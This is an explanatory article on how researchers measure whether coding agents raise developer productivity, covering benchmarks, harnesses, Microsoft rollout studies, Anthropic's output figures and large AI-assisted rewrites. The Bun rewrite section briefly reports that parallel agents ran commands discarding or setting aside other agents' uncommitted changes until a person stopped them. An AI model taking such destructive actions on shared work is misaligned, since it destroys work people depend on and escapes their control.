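# Measuring whether coding agents make developers more productive on real codebases

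## What a coding agent does and what can be measured about its work

Coding agents are AI systems that read a software project's files, edit its code and run its tests, over many steps and with little human help. Well-known examples include Claude Code (made by Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and the agents in GitHub's Copilot. Employers, developers and economists want to know whether people finish more real work with these tools than without them, and whether each new generation of AI models helps more than the last. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review from Leipzig University by Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, found that published results range from large time savings to slower work. Some of that spread reflects real differences between tools, tasks and people, but a lot of it comes from researchers measuring different things. The easiest way to see this is to follow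 one piece of work from start to finish.

### From a bug report to a merged change

A software project lives in a repository, a collection of files together with the history of every change to them. Developers save their work there in small, reversible bundles called commits. Work often begins with an issue, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature. A developer starts a branch (a separate line of work on the same code), commits changes to it, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add those changes to the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, automated checks then run, colleagues comment line by line, the author updates the proposal, and someone merges it, which makes the changes part of the project. A maintainer is a person with the authority to accept or reject changes. The project periodically packages its code into a numbered release.

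In a hypothetical invoicing program, each customer has a billing day. Customers whose billing day is the 31st get no invoice in April because the code skips dates that do not exist. Someone files an issue asking for these customers to be invoiced on the last day of the month instead. A developer starts a coding agent in the repository, pastes in the issue and asks for a fix.

The agent searches for the code that computes invoice dates, opens that file and two others that depend on it, and runs the existing tests. They all pass because none of them covers the 31st. The agent writes a new test for April, confirms that it fails, changes the calculation to fall back to the last day of the month, and runs all the tests again. They all pass, including the new one. The agent commits the change and opens a pull request.

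The maintainer reads the pull request and points out a fault in a comment. The program works out each invoice date from the previous one, so a customer whose billing day is the 31st will be invoiced on 30 April, then on 30 May, and never return to the 31st. The agent changes the code to keep the original billing day, adds a test for May and updates the pull request. The maintainer then merges it.

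Her comment is an example of steering, a human message or interruption that corrects or redirects an agent during a task. Without it, the fix would have been wrong. If the first version had been right, the fix would have been a one-shot success, meaning the agent succeeded in a single attempt with no correction after the first instruction.

The agent's steps in this story are typical. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives nearly the same sequence for a request to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit, and run the tests again. It also notes that the user can interrupt at any point by stopping the agent or typing a correction while it works. In the simplest pattern in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, each user prompt starts one such loop, and the user directs every turn.

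### The model and the harness

A coding agent consists of a model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, which is the software that supplies the tools and manages what text the model receives. In the invoicing example, the model only produced a request to run a command, and the harness ran it.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes each step of the exchange in OpenAI's agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It sends this to the model as tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for. If the model returns a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The loop stops when the model returns an ordinary message instead. Because each prompt contains everything so far, prompts keep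 growing, and a turn with hundreds of tool calls can exhaust the context window, the most text the model can handle in one call. Codex avoids this by replacing the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

A test of a model is therefore always a test of that model in some harness. How much the harness matters depends on the conditions. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) ran one model on 169 tasks with a very small context window of 20,480 tokens. When the harness shortened old tool results and intervened after repeated failures, the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. The difference nearly vanished with a window of 262,144 tokens, so the result applies mostly to small context windows.

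Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three harnesses as shipped by their makers and found that no harness led consistently. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one harness. But OpenCode, one of the harnesses, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 percentage points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. For some models, cost varied more than success between harnesses. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

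### Three kinds of tool

Much of the research on AI and programming concerns tools that did far less than the agent in the invoicing example. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into three kinds. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and became widely available with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. Agents that work alongside the developer arrived in early 2025. They edit several files and run tests while the developer watches and approves. Agents that work alone carry out a whole task without supervision and return a pull request. GitHub introduced its own in May 2025.

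With autocomplete, the developer in the example would have had to find the faulty calculation herself, and the tool would have helped her type the repair. With an agent of the last kind, she could have assigned it the issue and left. According to GitHub's instructions, Copilot starts on the issue, raises a pull request and then requests a review. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* distinguishes this background agent from the "agent mode" in a developer's editor. The distinction is less clear elsewhere, and Demirer and colleagues point out that Claude Code and Codex can work either way, depending on the task and how closely the developer supervises.

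Autocomplete users spend their time writing code, while developers who delegate whole tasks to an agent spend it describing the tasks and reading the results. A study that times only the writing of code will therefore overstate how much time agents save.

### What each measure records

Suppose a benchmark used the invoicing bug as a task. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the task would usually contain a written instruction, a copy of the repository from before the fix, a reference solution, and hidden tests that the agent never sees. Some of those tests fail at the start and must pass afterwards, while others already pass and must keep passing. The agent gets credit only if it meets both requirements in full, and there is no partial credit.

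Suppose there are five tests of the first sort, for April, June, February, February in a leap year, and the return to the 31st in May. The agent's first version passes four and fails the one for May, so the benchmark records a failure. Lewis also reports the share of such tests that a change repairs, which here would be 0.8. If the person who wrote the tests had not thought of May, the same faulty code would have counted as a complete success. This is one of several ways in which tests can misjudge code.

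Agent A is the agent described above. Agent B, also invented, works on the same issue for longer and rewrites the scheduling code across nine files. It gets everything right the first time, but the maintainer needs nearly half an hour to read its changes. All the figures are made up.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | B |
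| Change merged | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Spending on the model | $0.60 | $4.80 | A |
| Human corrections | 1 | 0 | B |
| Human minutes, all people | 20 | 35 | A |
| Minutes saved, if the fix takes 60 by hand | 40 | 25 | A |
| Minutes saved, if the fix takes 30 by hand | 10 | −5 | A |

B would rank first on a benchmark or by a count of corrections, but someone paying the bills or a maintainer with a long queue would choose A. Counting merged pull requests would not distinguish A from B, and it would give this fix the same weight as a month's work on a new feature.

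The last two rows depend on how long the fix would have taken by hand, which nobody observed. This is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same work without the tool (or, when comparing model generations, without the newer model). Uplift, the factor by which AI increases a developer's output or speed, depends on it directly. If the fix takes an hour by hand, agent A gives an uplift of 3 in human time and agent B about 1.7. If a developer who knows the code could do it in half an hour, A's uplift falls to 1.5 and B makes the work slower, even though neither agent has changed.

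Failed attempts also cost money, so spending across many tasks should be measured per solved task. Cost per solved task is total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks solved. An agent with a low cost per attempt can still have a high cost per solved task if it seldom succeeds.

Real agents can rank differently by tasks solved than by tokens used. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran the model Qwen 3.6 Plus on 50 tasks in several harnesses. It solved 50% of them in OpenCode and 48% in Goose, a difference well within chance. But OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose's 28,000.

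That ratio is probably too large. Goose's figure works out to about 750 tokens per step, which is very little for a program that sends the whole conversation back to the model each time, and Vats and Golev list differences in how harnesses count tokens among the likely causes. Liu and Han priced every run from the vendor's list and found a gap of three to four times at the top of their range, which is a safer guide to how much harnesses can differ. Dan and colleagues found a smaller gap between harnesses. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one and 2.6 million in another, with success rates 1.5 points apart.

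Measures other than the pass rate have become more important as pass rates have risen. All eleven systems that Dan and colleagues tested solved at least 87% of the tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 99.4%. They add that small differences among the strongest systems do not reflect differences in capability.

### Why productivity has no single count

Productivity is output per unit of input. For a factory making one kind of bolt, that is bolts per hour of labour. Software has no such uniform unit of output. Demirer and colleagues treat its production as a chain from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases, and a researcher can count output at any point along it. There are also several inputs, including the developer's hours, the reviewers' hours and the money spent on tokens.

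Suppose a team merges 30 pull requests in a month with agents, up from 20 before, for the same number of working hours. Merged pull requests per hour have risen by 50%. The count would be the same whether the team did 50% more work, split the same work into smaller pull requests, or merged changes that someone will have to repair later.

Researchers stopped measuring productivity with a single number some time ago. Early work relied on lines of code, while the SPACE framework, which several recent studies use, covers developers' satisfaction and well-being, the quality of results, the amount of activity, collaboration, and how smoothly work flows. The measures now in use are not very consistent, though. Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants, 27 explicitly about productivity and 18 about related outcomes such as satisfaction. They found 187 distinct markers, their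 word for anything a study treats as a sign of productivity, from the number of commits to developers' reports of stress. The typical paper in each group used five markers.

Papers that appear to use the same measure often do not. Studies differed even in how they measured task completion time, the obvious candidate for a common measure. Some timed it with a clock, while others asked developers to rate it on a scale. The tasks also differed, with some studies setting artificial exercises and others using real work. Wittig and colleagues conclude that such results can usually be compared only in direction (faster or slower), not in size.

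The reported effects also differ by type of measure. Of the 167 effects in the productivity papers, 63% were positive. The share was 71% for effects based on people's perceptions and 55% for objective measurements. Wittig and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because several effects often came from the same paper. The questionnaires may explain some of the gap. A developer who disagrees that an AI tool has improved her productivity could mean that it made no difference or that it slowed her down, and her answer doesn't show which. The review covers chatbots and autocomplete as well as agents and leaves out fully automated benchmarks, so it is a better guide to how the field measures productivity than to how much the latest agents help.

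Researchers and developers draw three different conclusions from this evidence. The first is that coding agents already raise developers' output substantially, and that newer agents raise it more. The second, for which Demirer and colleagues are a main source, is that agents have greatly increased the amount of code people write but have increased the amount of software produced much less. The third is that higher benchmark scores have not yet led to more work getting done.

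## The view that agents already raise developers' output substantially

People who hold this view start with company records of who used a coding agent, on which days, and how many pull requests each person merged. They argue that the number of merged pull requests has risen too much, and for too long, to be explained by a burst of enthusiasm for a new tool. They also point to Anthropic, where staff merge several times as much code as they used to, and to rewrites of large programs that nobody would have paid for a few years ago.

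### The rollout at Microsoft

In early 2026, Microsoft's engineers had access to two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, the latter from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used automatically recorded usage data to follow tens of thousands of engineers through the rollout. They estimated that adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than they would have without the tools.

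The researchers used a synthetic control, a method that predicts one group's results from the records of other groups, to estimate how many pull requests adopters would have merged without the tools. For the adopter group, they selected engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January 2026 and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week window before the rollout. For comparison, they sampled engineers who created pull requests but never used either tool, split them at random into ten groups, and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per engineer per day.

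A statistical model was fitted to data from the 461 days before the rollout to relate the adopters' daily average to those ten series. It then used the ten series to predict the adopters' average for the 115 days after the rollout, up to 29 April. If it predicted 0.50 merged pull requests per engineer per day and the adopters merged 0.62, the lift would be 24%.

This comparison removes the effect of anything that influences both groups alike, such as holidays, company events and a general rise in pull requests. The effect sizes compatible with the data range from 14.5% to 33.7% (95% interval).

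Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, including code completion, chat and an agent mode. The 24.0% is therefore the gain from adding command-line agents to older AI tools, and a comparison with no AI might have given a larger number. The result is also some evidence that newer tools help more than older ones.

The gain lasted through the four months, at 29.4% in February (interval 17.7 to 44.4) and 20.0% from March to the end of April (7.4 to 35.9). Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of the code editor Cursor, where the gain faded within a few months, and suggest newer tools as one explanation. But their intervals are wide enough to be consistent with either a steady effect or one that shrank by a third by spring.

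### Whether the adopters would have merged more anyway

Microsoft engineers chose whether to use the tools rather than being assigned them at random. The results could therefore reflect a selection effect, a bias caused by systematic differences between adopters and other engineers. Fixed differences cause little bias here because the model predicts adopters' output partly from their own earlier record, but a change that coincides with adoption could still distort the estimate. For example, an engineer who starts a large project in January may try a new agent for it, and then merge more code because of the project rather than the agent.

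Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran a placebo test by repeating the analysis with a pretend rollout on 6 October 2025. The estimated lift was −1.1% (interval −10.6 to 8.6). So adopters' output was not already rising relative to their colleagues' in the autumn, and the method does not produce a 24% lift without a real rollout. However, the test would miss a change that began in January, and its interval allows for a bias of several percentage points.

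The researchers also found that the best predictor of whether an engineer tried Copilot CLI was whether colleagues used it. An engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager already used it than when none did. Previous output was a weaker predictor. Engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds than those who had created none. Adopting a tool because colleagues use it is less likely to distort a comparison of output than adopting it ahead of a busy month. But colleagues also share deadlines, so a team with a big release coming may take up the tool together.

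A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with and without the tools, so it did not need non-adopters for comparison. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more when they used one on five or more. But someone who programs on five days has more chances both to use an agent and to merge code than someone who spends two of those days in meetings. The analysis did not adjust for hours of coding, so the 50.1% includes both the effect of the agent and the effect of programming all week. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat it only as an association.

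An earlier study at the same company did adjust for hours. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, examined 16,223 engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. It covers Copilot inside the editor and excludes the command-line agent. Their model has this form:

log of expected pull requests = engineer + week + *a* × coding hours + *b* × browser hours + level of Copilot use

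The engineer term accounts for whatever stays constant about a person, such as skill or team, and the week term accounts for whatever affects everyone at once. The last term measures the difference between two weeks in which the same person worked similar hours but used Copilot to different degrees. The level of use is the week's total of suggestions, prompts and acceptances. The table gives the increase in completed pull requests relative to weeks with no use. Its last two columns cover only projects hosted on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform.

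| Copilot interactions in the week | All pull requests | Touching seven or more files | Excluding documentation and configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–41 | +21.0% | +11% | +21% |
| 42–164 | +39.4% | +47% | +51% |
| 165 or more | +40.5% | +70% | +58% |

These figures could understate the gain. If Copilot lets someone finish a task in fewer hours, the model attributes the saving to the change in hours rather than to Copilot.

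Heilman and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Use of Microsoft's AI assistant in Word, Excel and Teams had almost no relation to pull requests (at most about 3%), which suggests that engineers weren't just using more AI of every kind in weeks when they felt energetic. One engineer's Copilot use was also only weakly related to teammates' pull requests (1–2%), whereas a team deadline that raised both Copilot use and output should have produced a stronger relation. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in heavy-use weeks, so they were not simply swapping reviewing for writing.

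When the researchers counted days of use instead of interactions, the estimate for the heaviest users rose from 40.5% to 54%. They regard days of use as largely a proxy for days spent coding, which is a good reason to give the rollout study's 24.0% more weight than its 50.1%.

Neither study can fully account for the kind of work developers were doing. Copilot offers suggestions as a developer types, so a week of writing new code triggers more of them than a week of hunting for one obscure bug, even if the hours are the same. The week of new code will usually produce more pull requests too. Heilman and colleagues accept that easier tasks could raise both numbers, and that only a randomised experiment would settle the question. They consider one infeasible at Microsoft because nearly everyone there already has the tool, and taking it away would measure the effect of losing it rather than gaining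 it.

### What the extra pull requests contain

Even a real rise in merged pull requests might come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards small, frequent pull requests, and they do not break down the 24.0% increase by size. The breakdown in the earlier study counts against this explanation, at least for the editor version of Copilot. The steepest rise was in pull requests touching seven or more files, whereas splitting work should have increased the number of small ones most.

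Large pull requests are not necessarily valuable, though. In the invoicing example, agent B rewrote code across nine files to make a repair that agent A made with a much smaller change. Agents that change more files than necessary would produce the same pattern in the table.

Developers would have skipped some of the extra work if they didn't have agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues drew on 609 survey responses from people who had attended an internal event on agents. One respondent had split a huge test project into five files and said they would never have taken this on before. Such work has some value, but probably less than the work developers already prioritized. If so, the number of pull requests will rise faster than their total value.

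Outside Microsoft, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied output and one aspect of code quality at companies that made Cursor's agent the default way of using that editor. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), these companies merged 39% more pull requests than similar companies that did not use the agent. Reverts, where a team undoes a change it has merged, did not rise significantly in the short run, and the share of bug fixes fell, as one would expect if the extra code was about as sound as the rest.

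Sarkar had data on tens of thousands of developers, but the 39% figure comes from comparing 24 organisations with only eight others. Companies differ in many ways besides their editor, and one or two unusual companies can shift the result substantially in a comparison group that small. The short-run revert rate also misses faults that surface months later.

### Which tools and which engineers

The rollout study also compared the two agents among engineers who used only one of them. Claude Code users merged 11.4% more pull requests in weeks when they used it (interval 9.4 to 13.6), while Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more (23.0 to 26.8). This surprised Murphy-Hill and colleagues because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for this sort of work. They suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI may fit Microsoft's way of working better.

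The comparison is weak evidence about which agent is better, because Microsoft gave Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals, so the two groups of users worked in different parts of the company. It also doesn't compare models, because Copilot can run Anthropic's models too. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used Copilot mostly with Claude Opus to help prepare the paper.

All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, encourages its staff to use them and owns the maker of Copilot CLI. They disclose this and say that it may have shaped their questions and interpretation. Microsoft's interest is most direct in the ranking of the two tools. It has somewhat less at stake in the overall lift, which includes a competitor's product, but as a seller of coding agents it still has reason to welcome that result. Heilman and colleagues also work at Microsoft, and Murphy-Hill is an author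 of both papers, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

Gains differed by career stage. At three days of use a week, mid-level engineers merged 21.3% more pull requests, and both more junior engineers and more senior managers gained more than that. Length of service showed a similar pattern. People who had been at Microsoft for 5 to 15 years gained 21.5%, while newer and longer-serving colleagues gained more. (These estimates assume that each extra day of use adds the same amount, which puts them a little above the 15.0% in the main analysis. They are best compared with each other.)

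People in their first year gained the most. Murphy-Hill and colleagues excluded anyone with less than six months' service, but they warn that the others in their first year may still have been settling in, and new hires merge more code as they learn the job whether or not they use an agent.

The result for junior engineers seems inconsistent with what developers told the researchers. One survey respondent thought that agents suited experienced people, who can split up a task and judge the result, and doubted that juniors could use them as effectively. Sarkar's data are consistent with this view. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article on his study, reports that more experienced developers were more likely to have the agent plan before it wrote code, and that people who planned first accepted more of its output.

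Both findings can be true. The Microsoft figures are percentage gains over each person's own baseline, so a junior engineer who merges few pull requests can show a large percentage gain by merging only a few more. Junior engineers also had 13–14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI, so those who did may have been unusually keen.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The gains at Microsoft look small next to those at Anthropic, where agents do most of the coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged.

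Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because line counts measure quantity and not quality. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

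Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, argued in July 2026 that one can infer a good deal about productivity even from the number of lines of code. He calculates that, if a line of code is still worth what it used to be, agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

He starts from the fact that coding is only part of the job. A researcher also thinks, writes, plans experiments and talks to people. Kwa combines the two with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

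output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median answer he got when he asked people. He also assumes that AI does not help with the other half of the job. If code then rises by a factor of 8, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This result depends heavily on β, and would fall to 2 if coding took only a third of researchers' time.

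The formula also makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If researchers cannot use more code until they have done more thinking, the eightfold increase might be worth much less. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula:

uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

In this formula, *g* is how many times faster researchers code per hour, and σ measures how easily code and other work can replace each other. A low σ means each is nearly useless without the other. Kwa doesn't know either number for Anthropic, but the eightfold total links them, because total code is speed multiplied by time spent coding.

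If σ is low, researchers will use the time they save on coding to catch up on other work. They could then produce eight times as much code only if agents had made coding extremely fast. If σ is high, they will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The uplift barely changes:

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
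| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the first formula) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

This stability is partly luck, because the effect of σ nearly cancels when code output rises by about 7.4 times, which is close to the eightfold increase. Still, it answers the objection that bottlenecks outside coding must absorb most of the gain. Bottlenecks that severe would also have kept researchers from producing eight times as much code.

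Kwa next drops the assumption that agents speed up all code equally and supposes they help much more with low-stakes code, such as a quick script, than with code where mistakes have serious consequences. If each kind used to take half of coding time, he estimates a speedup of 22.6 for low-stakes code, 2.8 for high-stakes code, and an uplift of 2.49. Over the range of splits he finds plausible, uplift falls between 2.33 and 2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5.

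This argument depends on a line of code written in 2026 being worth as much as one written before 2025. In the simplest version of the model, uplift is the square root of the real increase in code, so it drops below 2 if that increase is less than fourfold. The conclusion therefore fails if the line count overstates the increase by more than a factor of two.

AI might well lead developers to write more lines of code for the same task. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure. Dividing the eightfold increase in lines by 1.83 gives about 4.4, and his model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

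He replies that wordier code cannot explain the recent growth. Output per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Agents were already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that newer models are not much wordier than older ones.

A line of code can also lose value for reasons other than wordiness. Kwa's colleagues at METR use agents to build things they would not bother to write by hand, such as a viewer for the dependencies between tasks in a project. Researchers may also spend more time coding than is useful because they now enjoy it more.

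Nate Rush, also at METR, thinks these problems defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, he says, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. The simplest model then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush agrees that a doubling for a single researcher is plausible, but he objects to drawing so strong a conclusion from one metric. He also doubts that it is as clear as Kwa assumes which population the average describes.

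Kwa's argument about bottlenecks is stronger than Rush's, but neither has measured the value of Anthropic's new code. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by sampling merged changes from before and after and judging what each one accomplished. Even Rush's numbers would imply a substantial gain.

Doubling researchers' output would not double the overall pace of Anthropic's research, which also depends on computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI had made its overall progress faster, but by much less than double. Kwa considers this consistent with a larger uplift in researchers' output. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a little more than half the weight and computing power the rest, so that a 2.83-fold uplift in output speeds up research overall by a factor of 1.77.

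The quarterly figures are also the most direct evidence in this debate that newer models help more. Output per person more than tripled in half a year, while Anthropic's staff moved to stronger models. But the staff may also have got better at using agents and handed over more of their work, so the figures do not show how much of the rise came from the models.

### Rewriting whole programs

Some of the most striking examples are rewrites, in which a team translates a program into another programming language. Engineers have long considered rewrites a trap because they take years and leave users with roughly the same program. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, argues that AI has made them more worthwhile, and lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord, Bun and GitHub.

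Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days of May 2026. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448.

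At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. For each one that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons the code was wrong. Early on, the agents disrupted each other by running commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, and Sumner had to stop them and change their instructions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days. Much of the remaining time went into getting the result to compile and pass Bun's tests.

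The model usage before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The new version passed the whole test suite on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted. It also introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), which the team has since fixed.

Doing three years of engineering in 11 days would be an uplift of around 100-fold, but Sumner says that the team would never have done the rewrite by hand, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time. Bun gained the value of having the Rust version, minus the cost of making it. Three engineers' salaries for a year are a poor guide to that value, since nobody would have paid them to do the rewrite.

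GitHub moved more slowly. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks. The team replaced the old code piece by piece through 128 human-reviewed pull requests and kept shipping releases throughout. Toub (2026) says in GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. That sum excludes the time people spent reviewing the pull requests, which averaged roughly 6,000 lines of new Rust each.

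These projects show that agents can carry out some very large pieces of work, but not how much time they save on average. Nobody ran the same rewrite without agents, so the time saved is an estimate by someone who took part. Companies are also more likely to publish a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned. Both companies also had a commercial interest in the tools they used. GitHub used its own Copilot, while Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner was using an unreleased Anthropic model.

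Rewrites also suit agents unusually well. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and Bun had tests with more than a million individual checks, written in a language the rewrite did not affect. The invoicing bug had no old program to match and no comparable tests.

Bun's rewrite is also an extreme example of how counting pull requests can understate work, since it was merged into the main version as a single pull request that added about a million lines. But counting those lines would overstate how much new software it produced, because Sumner tried to change Bun's behaviour as little as possible, and users were meant to notice fewer crashes and leaks.

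## The view that extra code has produced much less extra software

Some economists and software researchers think that gaps like the one between Bun's million new lines and what its users gained have become common. They agree that agents have greatly increased how much code developers write, but releases have risen much less. Lines, commits and pull requests only become useful to other people once someone turns them into working software and releases it.

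The main evidence comes from a May 2026 study by Demirer and colleagues. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured their output at each stage, from lines of code to releases.

### From commits to releases

The researchers worked out who used which tool from confidential Microsoft records of Copilot use and from traces in public repositories. Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, so they counted a developer as a Claude Code user from the day that developer first committed a change to such a file.

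They then ran a matched event study, which lines up adopters by the week they adopted a tool and compares each with a similar non-adopter. For most tools, they matched each adopter with someone who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Among the candidates, they picked the person with the closest number of commits over the preceding 11 weeks. They went back a year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately, which would have hidden part of the effect.

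Suppose an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10, while her match goes from 4 to 5. Her commits rise by 150% and her match's by 25%, so the estimated effect is 125%. The table gives average effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed. Supervised agents work alongside the developer, and unsupervised agents carry out whole tasks alone.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unsupervised agents | Sum |
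|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests created | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues report that commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with autocomplete and supervised agents, and 180% when a third type of tool is added. With all three, the number of projects rises by about 50% and the number of releases by about 30%.

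Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 30% figure counts the effect of unsupervised agents as zero. The researchers did not estimate that effect because these agents cannot publish a release themselves. Autocomplete and supervised agents together raise commits by 145% and releases by 30%, still nearly a fivefold difference.

The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts for more than someone who goes from 100 to 110. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, but by 62% among the most active quarter, who make more than three quarters of the commits. Weighting the four groups by their earlier output lowers the overall gain from 109% to about 70%.

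The 20% figure for releases covers only a minority of the sample. A percentage change needs a starting value above zero, so the researchers had to leave out everyone with no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. Someone who published a program for the first time with an agent's help therefore isn't counted in the 20%.

As at Microsoft, people may also have adopted new tools just as they started a busy period. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. GitHub Pro had no clear long-run effect on commits, while Docker adopters' commits settled 23% above those of their matches. Docker itself may make people more productive, so the researchers treat the 23% as an upper limit on the bias, which is far below the 109% for supervised agents.

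The margin over Docker is smaller for releases, which rose by 12% after developers adopted Docker, 20% after they adopted supervised agents and 10% after they adopted autocomplete. If the whole Docker effect is bias, supervised agents raised releases by only about 8%, and the gap between the increases in code and in releases is wider than in the headline figures.

Wordy code doesn't explain the gap between commits and releases, because it adds lines, not commits. Splitting work into smaller commits would raise the number of commits, but the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

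### New apps and their audiences

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores, because a release on GitHub may have no users. Developers published 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month on Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. New apps on Google Play had been declining for years but recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

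However, people did not use new apps more. The researchers added up the ratings (on Apple's store) or downloads (on Google's and Chrome's) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals stayed roughly flat on the Apple and Google stores and kept falling on Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

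Most of the additional apps therefore seem to reach almost nobody. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether this is because the apps are worse or because users have no more attention to give. If people spend the same total time on new apps as before, doubling the number of apps will halve the average audience even if quality stays the same. The totals also don't measure an app's value to a single small firm, which could be high even with nine users.

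The number of new apps on the App Store at least doubled, which is hard to reconcile with a 30% rise in releases. Many of the extra apps probably come from people who had released nothing before they had agents, and the GitHub figure leaves those people out. Neither the GitHub data nor the app store data covers software that companies write for internal use, which Quartz (2026) points out is a large share of the industry.

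### How human work could limit the whole

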